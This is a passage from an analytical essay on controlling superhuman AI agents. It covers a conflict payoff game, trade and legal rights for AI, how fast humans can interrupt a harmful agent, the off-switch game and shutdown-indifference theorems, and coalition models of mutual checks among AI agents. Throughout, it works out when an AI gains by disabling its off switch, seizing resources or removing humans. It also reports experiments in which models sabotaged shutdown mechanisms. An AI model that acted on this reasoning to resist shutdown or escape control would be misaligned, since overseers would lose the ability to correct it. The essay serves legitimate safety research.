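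The model has two players, humans and AI systems. Each can either attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and get on with its own affairs. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for the humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if they had left each other alone. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Salib and Goldstein say that only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers, and acknowledge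 that other games might fit the situation.

Humans could try to avoid a conflict by promising not to delete the AI. Salib and Goldstein model this as a transfer from humans to the AI. Humans still make it work for them, but they treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, which would get it 1,000. However, the arrangement works only if the AI gets more than 1,000 and humans keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone, so the two sides need more than 4,000 to divide. If the prize for a one-sided attack were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because humans would gain by breaking it.

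They therefore propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, since the winner would leave no court to enforce it. But a court could enforce an ordinary sale. In their example, a buyer and a seller each gain 3 if both keep their word, but if one cheats, the cheater gains 5 and the other gets nothing. If the victim can sue, cheating leaves each of them with 2, so both prefer to keep their word. An AI might, for example, sell a vaccine in exchange for computing time. It would need property rights to keep what it earned, and protection against deliberate damage, since otherwise people could back every offer with a threat to damage it.

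An attack can happen only once, so repeated trade can eventually be worth more. At 3 per exchange, 1,667 exchanges bring each side 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Both sides then have a reason to keep the peace even if nobody enforces a treaty. An AI with assets and business prospects also has something to lose, so courts can fine it.

This result depends on how much the players value the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that it would generally just require more exchanges. That is true only for very small discounts. If each exchange counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3,000, less than the 5,000 needed. In their example, the discount would have to be below 0.06 per cent per exchange. This condition might not be hard to meet if the parties traded thousands of times a day, but it could be hard if the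 agent thought that humans might turn on it next year.

The exchanges must also have no fixed end, as Salib and Goldstein note. An agent that expected to have robots for all its physical work in five years would know roughly when it would stop needing people. Humans could work this out too and might decide to attack first.

Even when both sides would gain most from peace, each has to trust the other. If trade will be worth 5,001 in total, the agent should choose peace only if it is more than 99.9 per cent sure that humans won't attack. If trade will be worth 10,000, 17 per cent is enough. Salib and Goldstein recognise that mutual attack remains a possible outcome of their game. They recommend granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak, because humans would have to give something up to do so, which would make it a convincing sign that they meant to trade.

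### Comparative advantage and its limit

The bargain lasts only while people have something to sell. They could sell land and computers for a time, but Salib and Goldstein accept that the agent would eventually have bought all it wanted, and that the bargain would then depend on human labour remaining valuable. They think it could, even if AI systems became better than people at everything, because of *comparative advantage*. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less to do that task than another producer would.

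In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, because controlling robots to do it would take computing time away from finding primes.

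The argument requires that people not need whatever the AI is short of. An AI short of chips can pay people in food and medicine, but one short of energy has to weigh keeping people alive against using that energy itself. Salib and Goldstein say it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope that a powerful AI would escape the shortage by, for example, developing nuclear fusion, but an AI that wanted ever more primes could use the new energy too. Chips are made with energy, land and materials, so a shortage of chips may become a shortage of those things once the AI can build its own factories.

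The more basic problem is that comparative advantage compares trading only with leaving each other alone. It explains why Alice hires Betty, assuming she cannot take Betty's office. Suppose the land, electricity and materials that support one person would yield the agent 10 if it used them itself, while trading with that person yields 1. Trading is better than leaving the person alone, as the theory says. But taking the resources yields 10 minus whatever the agent loses in taking them, so taking is better than trading if those losses are below 9.

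The repeated game obscures this comparison because its gains from trade grow forever while the prize for attacking stays at 5,000. A victorious agent could keep using the land and power stations it seized. If they yielded more each year than trade with their former owners would have, a longer time horizon would not make peace the better choice. Salib and Goldstein could reply that an economy with people in it would grow faster than one without them. That is plausible while people do work that the agent finds difficult or expensive, but less so as robots improve.

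### The cost of conflict

Salib and Goldstein base their case on the losses and risks of war as well as on trade. A war uses up weapons and destroys part of what the winner hoped to gain, and the attacker may lose. In their example, a war destroys 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect an average of 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than that.

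The same arithmetic still makes a settlement possible when one side is much stronger, because war destroys resources, but the weaker side would have to give up nearly everything. Suppose the agent has a 95 per cent chance of winning, and war would destroy only 5 per cent of resources. The agent can expect to get about 90 per cent of resources by fighting, so it will accept peace only if people keep less than about 10 per cent.

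People could try to make an agent lose more by taking things by force. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over, which would hurt the AI far more than it hurt people. In the earlier example, trade would become the better choice if taking made the agent lose 9.5 instead of 5. But the agent must believe that the system would work and must be unable to disable it first. The threat also weakens as the agent builds up its own stock of chips.

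### Reputation and the few people it needs

An agent that robs people might also damage its reputation. Salib and Goldstein mention briefly that repeated small contracts might help each side build a reputation for dealing fairly, which could strongly deter ordinary theft. Suppose an agent trades with a thousand people and gains 1 from each. If it robbed one of them of resources worth 10, the rest might stop dealing with it, and it would lose 999 to gain 10. But if it robbed all thousand at once, it would gain 10,000 and lose only the 1,000 it gained from trade, with no other trading partners left to drive away. It would do this whenever its other losses came to less than 9,000. Reputation protects people from a complete takeover only if other parties would survive it, the agent would need their trust, and they would care about what it had done.

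There is evidence that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite a 1999 review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. All of this evidence concerns people and states that could not replace their trading partners with machines.

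Even among humans, trade has not always protected people from one another. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the property of merchants it suspected of being secret Jews and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to do business in Portugal. This made the country poorer, but the Inquisition kept what it seized. Salib and Goldstein use the case to show why AI systems would need legal protection from people, but it also shows that a bad reputation may not stop a robber if others bear the loss.

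A superhuman agent might also need only a small fraction of humanity, such as the skilled workers who run data centres, power stations and chip factories. If it depended on a million engineers, it could treat them as a winning coalition, paying them lavishly and neglecting everyone else. The engineers could protect the rest by refusing to work unless the agent treated everyone decently, but, like the hundred officers, each would have to trust the others to refuse as well.

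Salib and Goldstein recognise that property rights could help an AI to stop needing people. It might use its earnings to improve itself or buy weapons, and the war they hoped to avoid would come later and be harder to survive. They propose attaching duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to get better at particular tasks that people still do best. This would deliberately keep an AI dependent on people. It could work while the AI valued its trade with people more than its independence. But the closer the AI came to self-sufficiency, the more it would gain by breaking the rule and the less it would mind losing that trade.

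## Stopping an agent that does not want to be stopped

People can still use force against an agent that fears no penalty and needs nobody's help, but they have to manage it in time. Somebody must notice that the agent is doing harm, decide that it has to stop, have the authority to stop it, reach the machines it runs on, and act. If these five steps take times t₁ to t₅, and the harm becomes irreversible after a time T, interruption succeeds only when

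t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅ < T

Suppose an AI agent at a bank starts emptying customers' accounts, and after 40 minutes the money is beyond recovery. The staff take 10 minutes to notice, 15 to decide that this isn't a legitimate operation, 20 to find a manager with the authority to shut the agent down, 5 to log in to the right servers and 1 to stop it. The total is 51 minutes, which is too long. If the bank had authorised the engineer on duty to stop the agent, the total would have been 31 minutes. But an agent that worked ten times as fast would cut T from 40 minutes to 4, and the money would be gone before anybody noticed.

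An attempt to stop something can fail because a single step takes too long. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez describes a man whose shirt tightened around his throat after he fell on an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. They could see the danger, and anyone was allowed to press the marked stop button, but nobody did until a transit employee arrived. The man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

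### Courts, regulators and companies

Courts stop people mainly by *injunction*, an order to do something or to stop doing it. A judge can grant a temporary injunction quickly, but only after somebody has noticed an injury and found the money to sue. In 2011, the English High Court ordered unidentified people to stop spreading intimate pictures from a woman's missing phone. As Perez points out, such an order cannot undo what has already happened, and copies may spread faster than anyone can obtain an injunction. Final rulings take much longer. After LinkedIn blocked the company hiQ from copying data off its site with automated software, the two companies litigated for more than five years.

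An injunction orders a person or company to stop, and the court punishes disobedience. It does not physically stop anything, so it can stop an agent that ignores penalties only through a company that still controls the agent. Orders to delete a model are also hard to enforce, because an outsider cannot readily confirm that no copy survives. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had trained on customers' photographs without proper consent. The Commission had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had complied.

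Regulators in some industries can act without a court. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the European regulator followed the next day, and the United States the day after that, before anyone had established the cause. This was fast for a government, and it was easier because airlines know where their aircraft are and an aircraft cannot resist being grounded. Other officials have less power. If an American workplace inspector finds an imminent danger, the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to close the plant.

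A regulator who acts on weak evidence may also lose in court. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster in 2010, a judge blocked a six-month halt to deepwater drilling because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government issued a second, similar halt, but the risk of losing in court might still lead officials to wait for more evidence. Gathering it takes time, and a superhuman agent might leave very little.

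Few laws say who may stop an AI system. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Three of those apply to a system that is already running. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but gives no public authority the power to use it. Its deadlines for reporting a serious incident range from two to fifteen days. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open questions who should control a national off switch and when they should press it.

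Governments can still act quickly when a company cooperates. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take one of them down. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The order worked because Anthropic could cut off access and chose to obey.

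Companies are often best placed to stop their own systems, since they have the authority and the passwords. But they earn money by keeping the systems running, and they have to know that a misbehaving agent is theirs before they can stop it. In July 2026, OpenAI took four days to trace an attack on the AI company Hugging Face to its own agents, though Hugging Face had already stopped the attack without knowing its source.

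Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. In 972, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Of the remaining 241 cases, companies withdrew the system in 76, agencies ordered a halt in 58 and courts did so in 41. Cloud or platform providers cut the system off in 34, and a built-in technical cutoff worked in 32. The database contains only reported incidents, so it probably misses many stops that prevented harm. The two models agreed only 60 per cent of the time on whether a stop would have been feasible.

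Perez found 632 incidents in which someone could in principle have stopped the system but lacked either the legal authority or the technical means. Legal authority was missing in 506 of them, which suggests that better laws would do a lot of good. But in 30 of the 35 cases that involved systems acting autonomously, the technical means were missing, and legislators cannot create a working off switch by requiring one. Perez found only two incidents in the whole collection in which a system resisted being stopped, so the collection offers little evidence about how people would fare against a superhuman agent.

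### Reaching all of it

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes stopping one component of an agent from stopping the whole process. An agent's components may be in different places. Perez lists six points at which people could intervene: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different firms may control these points, and stopping one component can leave others running. Cutting the power doesn't recall messages the agent has already sent or cancel orders it has already placed.

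Even an agent that agrees to stop may leave other agents running. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) treats the decision to obey and the shutdown itself as separate events, and counts a system as shut down only if any agents working under it have shut down too. An abrupt halt can also be dangerous. Operators must shut down a chemical plant in a fixed order, because cutting the power at the wrong moment may cause an explosion. An agent in charge of such a plant would be hard to stop quickly even if it did not resist.

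People can improve their chances by making T longer. Perez suggests delaying when some actions become final, for example by holding a bank transfer before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. Delay has drawbacks, so he would limit it to actions that could do enough harm to justify it. Delay protects only against harms that pass through a system people control.

Some researchers propose chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their authorisation. An agent running on these chips would therefore stop by default. Stockpiling chips would also be much less useful to an agent facing a boycott, because with monthly licences it could hold out for at most a month. The scheme depends on officials having good evidence when they renew a licence, and it would not restrain an agent that could make its own chips.

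### The off-switch game

Engineers might avoid this race by building an agent that leaves its off switch alone. This is difficult because an agent usually has to be running to achieve its goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot fetching coffee therefore has a reason to disable its off switch, even if it doesn't fear death.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that uncertainty can remove this reason. In its model, a robot wants whatever is best for a human and has a plan whose value to that human is U, but it is unsure whether U is positive or negative. The robot can carry out the plan at once, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the plan, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

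A human who judges perfectly will allow the plan when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Deferring to her is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. Acting at once is worth E[U], the ordinary average. Deferring is never worth less than acting at once, and never worth less than zero, so the robot loses nothing by it. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, it strictly prefers to defer.

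Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7. Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9, because she blocks the plan whenever it would do harm. But suppose the judge is wrong 30 per cent of the time, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 6.3 − 0.6 = 5.7

This is less than 7, so the robot acts for the human's benefit without waiting. In this example, it will defer only if she errs less than about 18 per cent of the time.

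The overseer's mistakes lower the value of deferring to her from 9 to 5.7. Blocking good plans accounts for 2.7 of that 3.3 drop. If she stops the robot whenever she is in doubt, perhaps thinking this is safer, she gives it more reason to bypass her.

Suppose the robot gets better at planning, so that only one plan in a hundred is bad. Acting at once is worth 9.7, and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9.9. The robot will now defer only if she errs less than about 2 per cent of the time, because it has less to learn from her even though her judgement is as good as before. In practice her judgement would probably also get worse, because the plans of a more capable agent are harder to understand. Both effects weaken the robot's incentive to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the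 child an off switch. A superhuman agent might come to think the same about giving one to adults.

Human error does less damage if it is concentrated in unimportant decisions. Suppose the judge wrongly blocks the good plan 12 per cent of the time but wrongly allows the disastrous one only 2 per cent of the time. Deferring is then worth about 7.9, and the robot waits. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. The general lesson still holds, but the robot's willingness to wait depends on how well people can recognise the serious cases.

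The more important limitation is that the game assumes the robot wants what the human wants. If it has other goals, it learns nothing from her decision about what it should do, and waiting only creates a risk that she will switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a similar point about a human whose choices have no connection with U. To the robot, she is like lightning that might strike its power supply, and it has no reason to leave itself exposed. The game usefully explains why a well-meaning agent might accept an off switch, but people most need the switch when the agent has other goals.

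### Why indifference is hard to build

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to design agents that don't mind being stopped, whatever their goals. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best they could get was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such an agent has no reason to resist being stopped or to keep the switch working.

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied how interruptions affect agents that learn by trial and error. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for taking the shorter of two routes and 7 for the longer one, but staff interrupt half of its trips on the shorter route, and it earns nothing on those trips. It may conclude that the shorter route is worth 5 and start avoiding the staff, even though nobody taught it to dislike interruption. Orseau and Armstrong called a learner *safely interruptible* if interruptions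 do not distort what it learns in this way. Perez reports that they found a learner might come to avoid interruptions or to seek them, and that only some learning algorithms can be made safely interruptible. This early formal treatment of the problem mainly concerns what an agent learns from being interrupted. A more capable agent could work out what it would lose in a shutdown before anyone had tried one.

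The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) proved three theorems about agents of this more calculating kind. In Perez's summary, agents that satisfy some modest-looking conditions of rational choice will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button, even when this means giving up something else they value. As a simplified example, suppose an agent values finishing its job well at 10 and finishing it badly at 6, and its designers can set the value it places on being stopped. If that value is below 10, the agent gains by preventing shutdown when the job is going well. If it is above 6, the agent gains by getting itself stopped when the job is going badly. Every number is below 10 or above 6, so no fixed value avoids both problems. Designers could avoid them by making the agent value good and bad work equally, but it would then be useless because it would have no reason to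 do the job well.

Patience makes this worse, because an agent that cares about next month as much as today will accept a loss now to gain control of the button later. Thornley's theorems leave open whether designers could ensure that the agent loses more than it gains by interfering with the button. This would be difficult if the agent is better at finding ways to interfere with little loss than designers are at blocking them.

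In later work, Thornley proposes agents that have no preference between shorter and longer running times, but still prefer good work to bad when the running time is the same. This breaks the chain of comparisons in the example, because the agent no longer ranks being stopped against finishing the job. Whether training can produce such an agent at superhuman ability, and keep it that way, is a separate question.

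In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) require that an agent never block a shutdown that people want or cause one that they don't. Perez reports their proof that no ordinary scale of values can guarantee this. If an agent loses 1,000 points for disobeying a stop command, it will disobey whenever that gains it 1,001, so the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for its work. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon would therefore give the command absolute priority, just as words in a dictionary are ordered by their first letter before any later one. The agent would then stop even at a dangerous moment, so the systems around it must be able to handle a sudden stop.

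Such designs can also make an agent less useful. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that some proposed solutions carry a high "safety tax", and developers competing for customers may not want to adopt them.

There is some experimental evidence that AI models can resist shutdown. Perez reports that in more than 100,000 trials by Schlatter and colleagues on thirteen models, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task in up to 97 per cent of runs, even after being told to allow the shutdown. These tests were artificial. In a separate set of more realistic and harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16 per cent of the time, among the lowest rates for any kind of misbehaviour. Perez adds that a model only produces output, which an ordinary program then carries out, so whoever controls the program can revoke the model's access regardless of its output. This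 is a strong safeguard as long as people control the program.

### An agent that wants to be switched off

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes making shutdown the agent's main goal. The agent would do useful work only when it could not get itself shut down. A weak agent would be unable to reach the off switch, so it would do its job. An agent powerful enough to be dangerous would reach the switch and turn itself off.

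Conitzer imagines two containers, one inside the other. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an agent with any worrying ability could get out and reach the off switch just outside. The outer one is as strong as engineers can make it. If they worry that the agent might gain unrestricted internet access, for example, they could set up a web page that shuts the agent down as soon as it visits. Nobody would have to notice the new ability or decide how to respond, because the agent would have a strong reason to use the page.

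He sets out four conditions under which developers would never create a dangerous agent. Every dangerous agent must have a less capable predecessor that could already escape the inner container. Developers must build and test one of these predecessors before anything more powerful. That agent must press the switch immediately, and the developers must stop making stronger agents when it does. If all four hold, the proof is simple, because a weaker agent always presses the switch before developers build a dangerous one.

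Conitzer admits that these are strong assumptions. Designers would have to anticipate every dangerous ability, and a sudden jump in capability could produce an agent that was already superhuman when they first tested it. Training might also give the agent a different goal from the one they intended. Even the right goal could cause trouble. An agent that wants to be shut down might first change the world to make sure it stays off, or do something frightening so that people will shut it down. Threatening to delete it also wouldn't work as a punishment, because it wants to be shut down.

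The last condition depends on people. When an agent switches itself off, its developers lose a product and learn that they were close to building something very capable. Conitzer worries that they would strengthen the inner container and try again, perhaps repeatedly, until they had an agent that could do real damage before it found the switch. He also considers a case in which the container holds for years and people come to rely on the agent for their survival. If the agent then finds a way out, it will switch itself off as designed, and those people will lose the system that keeps them alive.

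## How a group of near-equals can restrain one member

Where people are too slow to stop a superhuman agent, other agents of about the same ability would have a better chance. A mutual check relies on these peers to stop one another, so people don't have to be faster or smarter than the agents. The arrangement resembles the uneasy peace among Hart's strong men, except that supporters of mutual checks want to create it deliberately.

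### Rivals, checks and balances, and a Leviathan

In a 2023 WIRED article, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, the science-fiction writer David Brin proposed rewarding AI systems for catching other AI systems that lie or cheat. He argued that only rivals have ever held powerful people in check, as when lawyers catch out other lawyers or companies expose their competitors. He expected that soon only AI systems would be quick enough to catch one another.

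Systems can accuse one another only if they are separate individuals, and Brin wants them to be of "relatively equal competitive strength". Each would have a "true name" and a "Soul Kernel", an identifying core that stays in one particular computer while the rest of the system can run anywhere. Anyone could check the kernel, like a driving licence, before dealing with the system, and could refuse to deal with a system that had none. A system that exposed a peer's wrongdoing might earn extra memory, processing power or access to physical resources. Less capable systems would need a more capable one to vouch for them.

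Brin declines to say how anyone would put an accused AI system on trial. Brin (2026) repeats the central idea that AI systems could hold each other accountable through competition, but doesn't mention kernels or fixed identities.

Bostrom worries that the first superhuman system will take over, and therefore wants people to give it the right goals. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann reply that if people could control that system well enough to choose its goals, they could use the same control to release many such systems, which would serve different owners and check one another. Their example is the US Constitution, whose framers set the parts of government against each other because they cared more about avoiding tyranny than about efficiency. OpenAI's founders held a similar view, and the paper quotes Sam Altman's expectation that "many, many AIs, will work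 to stop the occasional bad actors".

This reply is somewhat hasty, because giving one system good goals is a different task from keeping many systems roughly equal, and engineers who could do the first might be unable to do the second. Peterson and colleagues also argue that civilisation has already survived large institutions, which they regard as a kind of superintelligence, but these institutions consist of people, who can refuse orders.

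In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposes an "AI Leviathan", named after Hobbes's book. It is a group of AI systems that cooperate, with human help, against any system that tries to dominate the others. Hendrycks says the Leviathan is useless if one agent is more powerful than the rest combined.

Whether a group can restrain its strongest member depends on how unequally power is spread. Suppose there are ten agents, the second half as strong as the first, the third a third as strong, and so on. The other nine together have 1.9 times the strength of the first, and the next three together could beat it. If the second is instead a quarter as strong as the first, the third a ninth, the fourth a sixteenth, and so on, the other nine together have only 0.55 times its strength. Hendrycks thinks a very unequal distribution is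 quite possible, since wealth among people is already very concentrated.

### A theft that a group reversed

Ethereum is a computing network that many participants run jointly, with no central owner. In 2016, someone exploited a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the network, and took about $60 million. Participants then changed Ethereum's software to create a version of the network in which the theft had not happened. Peterson and colleagues discuss the case as a lesson in software security, but it is also a rare example of a mutual check. The participants had to notice the breach, attribute it to an account, agree that it was a breach, act together, and stop once they had dealt with it.

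The theft was easy to see because Ethereum's records are public, but most of what an AI agent does is hidden from public view. A peer could at least follow another agent's work at full speed, but equal ability would help the agent hide its actions as much as it would help the peer find them. Hendrycks compares a deceptive agent to Volkswagen's cars, which ran cleanly during emissions tests and polluted on the road. He suggests using AI systems to inspect the inner workings of other AI systems. An agent with something to hide would refuse, so the group would have to make inspection a condition of membership.

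Attribution was also simple, since participants only needed to know which account held the money. Brin's kernels are meant to make attribution simple for AI systems too. He ties them to hardware because he expects that future systems could forge any purely digital ID. But an agent could evade the kernels, as it could any other registration scheme, by using an unregistered helper, and it could leave evidence pointing to a rival.

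Participants disagreed about whether the DAO theft was wrong. The thief had done only what the program allowed, and many users believed that on Ethereum "code is law". Most accepted the change, but a minority kept the original version running. Under Brin's scheme, nobody has to define bad behaviour in advance, which he sees as an advantage. This makes the scheme adaptable, but it also makes joint action harder, because each agent has to guess whether the others will see the same act as a breach. Suppose it takes three agents to stop an offender, and each has an 80 per cent chance of judging a borderline act to be a breach. If they judge independently, all three will call it a breach only 51 per cent of the time. A clever offender would therefore keep to borderline acts, perhaps taking a little more than its share of computing power each week. Precise rules would help the agents agree, but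 would also be easier to evade.

The participants needed weeks to act together, and they had that time because the fund's rules delayed the thief's withdrawal. The thief also could not fight back. To restrain a superhuman agent, the group would have to be stronger than the agent and act before it could prepare.

Peterson and colleagues call the reversal a "terrible precedent", because participants who can undo a theft can also override an honest transaction. Any mutual check has this problem, since agents that combine to punish an offender will also be strong enough to attack innocent members afterwards. Each agent will know this before it agrees to join.

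### How foragers kept down bullies

People in small groups have found ways to stop one member from dominating the rest. *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, 1993) argues that many societies without strong leaders are equal because their members deliberately keep them so. When someone becomes domineering, the others join together to dominate him, using methods that range from mockery and disobedience to exile and, in extreme cases, killing. Boehm called this a *reverse dominance hierarchy* because the followers rule the would-be leader.

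His evidence was a large survey of societies that other anthropologists had described. He used it partly to argue against the view that equality follows automatically from how people live, for instance from owning little. Egalitarian behaviour appears in very different environments, which is easier to explain if people choose it. In a passage reprinted in P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation*, he traces it to a dislike of being dominated, which small communities turn into something like a policy.

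Boehm finds this pattern in societies without chiefs and even in the earliest chiefdoms, but not in authoritarian chiefdoms, kingdoms or early states. Lecture notes on his work from SIUE, a university in Illinois, describe most settled farming societies as fairly despotic and nomadic foragers who stored little food as highly egalitarian. Foragers live close together and own little, so a bully is easy to see and cannot hire guards. AI agents that run in separate data centres and can accumulate money and chips would not automatically have either safeguard.

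Foragers can also hurt one another. Hendrycks follows Boehm in stressing that weapons let a small person defeat a large one, and he warns that AI systems, by contrast, may have few weaknesses for others to exploit. If defence is much easier than attack, even equally strong agents might be unable to stop each other. Peterson and colleagues would like computers to be this hard to attack, and they describe seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a mathematical proof of security that holds however intelligent the attacker is, as long as its assumptions about the hardware are true. Such software would protect weaker agents from a stronger one, but it would also protect an offender from the group.

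Copying makes an AI agent's strength hard to measure, as well as making the agent hard to punish. The agent can become more powerful by running more copies, and Hendrycks suggests that AI systems could modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour. A bully among foragers takes years to grow up, so the others have time to get to know him. AI agents that check one another would have to measure each other's strength continually, because a measurement from last week might be useless.

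Hendrycks also takes from Boehm the lesson that human groups have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people learn to behave when others can punish them. A mutual check among powerful agents might similarly produce good behaviour without good motives, and the agents might then misbehave as soon as the check weakened.

### Which coalitions hold together

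A *coalition* is a group of agents that act together against another agent or group. The economist Gordon Tullock argued that when a few men seize power together, they tend to get rid of one another until a single ruler is left. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin published a formal model of this process in 2008, and in their model a group of rivals doesn't always shrink to one.

Each agent in the model has a fixed amount of power. A coalition can remove everyone else if it holds more than half of the total power of the agents still present. Removed agents lose everything and never come back. The survivors share a fixed prize in proportion to their power, so each wants the other survivors to have as little power as possible. Promises aren't binding, so an agent that helps remove a rival has to consider whether its partners will remove it next.

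A coalition is *stable* if no smaller stable coalition within it has more than half of its power. Because the definition refers to itself, we apply it to the smallest groups first. A single agent is always stable, since there is nobody else to remove it. A pair is stable only if its members are exactly equal, because otherwise the stronger one removes the weaker. These results let us test groups of three, then four, and so on. The agents that survive are the stable coalition with more than half of the total power, or the least powerful such coalition if there are several. If no smaller coalition qualifies, everybody stays.

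Suppose agents X, Y and Z have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Their total is 12, so a coalition needs more than 6 to remove a member. No agent has that much alone, but any two together do. If X and Y removed Z, Y would then hold more than half of the remaining 7 and would remove X, so X refuses to join. The weaker member of every other pair refuses for the same reason, and all three agents survive.

If an agent with power 10 joins, the total rises to 22, so a coalition needs more than 11. The original three have 12 and can trust one another because they are stable without the newcomer, so they remove it. The newcomer can't save itself by offering one or two of them an alliance, because it would have more power than its partners combined, and they know it would remove them afterwards.

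If the newcomer has power 13 instead, it holds more than half of the total of 25 and removes the other three. This is a small example of Hendrycks's condition. At exactly 12, neither side has more than half, so everyone stays. A fairly small change in the newcomer's power therefore determines which side survives.

Finally, suppose the newcomer has a power of only 0.1. Agents 3, 4 and 5 can remove it and remain stable, and each then gets a slightly larger share of the prize. Agent 5's share rises from 41.3 to 41.7 per cent. They might not bother if removing the newcomer took any effort, but nothing in the model protects it. This matters if humans are in the newcomer's position.

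None of these agents lost its place by breaking a rule. If the newcomer has power 6, agents 3, 4 and 5 still remove it because the prize is worth more to each of them without the newcomer. They do this even though it could never have dominated them and has done nothing wrong. A mutual check has to remove offenders and spare well-behaved members, but in this model an agent's conduct doesn't affect whether the others remove it.

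The model also suggests that the same distrust that makes a group stable may prevent it from expelling a real offender. Suppose agent 5 in the original trio starts stealing. Agents 3 and 4 together have enough power to remove it, but agent 3 won't help because it would be removed next. Agent 5 can work this out and keep stealing.

A milder penalty would avoid this. If agents 3 and 4 cut agent 5's power to 2 without removing it, the powers would be 2, 3 and 4, and the trio would still be stable. If they cut it below 1, agent 4 would be stronger than the other two combined and could remove them. So agent 3 can safely help punish agent 5 as long as the penalty isn't too severe. It also matters who gets the confiscated power. If agent 4 took all 3 units, it would have 7 and the other two would have 5 combined. Brin's plan to reward informers with memory and processing power carries the same risk,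 because a successful informer might become too strong for the others to check.

The number of members also matters. Suppose the agents in this model are nearly equal, without exact ties. A group of three is stable, but a group of four is not, because three of its members can remove the fourth and remain stable. Groups of five and six also shrink to three. A group of seven is stable because three members are less than half of it, and a coalition of four, five or six would later shrink to three, so some of its members would refuse to join. The next stable size is fifteen, so adding an eighth agent to a stable group of seven leads to an expulsion.

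These numbers are a poor basis for planning a real mutual check, because the model assumes that everyone knows everyone's exact power and that a coalition with 51 per cent of the power always wins, without losses. Exact ties also change the results. If three agents each have a power of 5, any two can remove the third and then live together safely, because neither can overpower the other. The more robust lesson is that agents will punish an offender only if they expect to be safe afterwards.

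AI agents might be able to make binding promises, perhaps by letting others inspect their code or by using contracts that a shared network enforces automatically. Agents 3 and 4 could then remove a thief without fear. But they could also remove an honest agent 5 and share the prize, since distrust would no longer protect it. Binding promises help only if agents promise the right things, such as to leave an agent alone unless a fair procedure has found it guilty.

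### Who pays for stopping an offender

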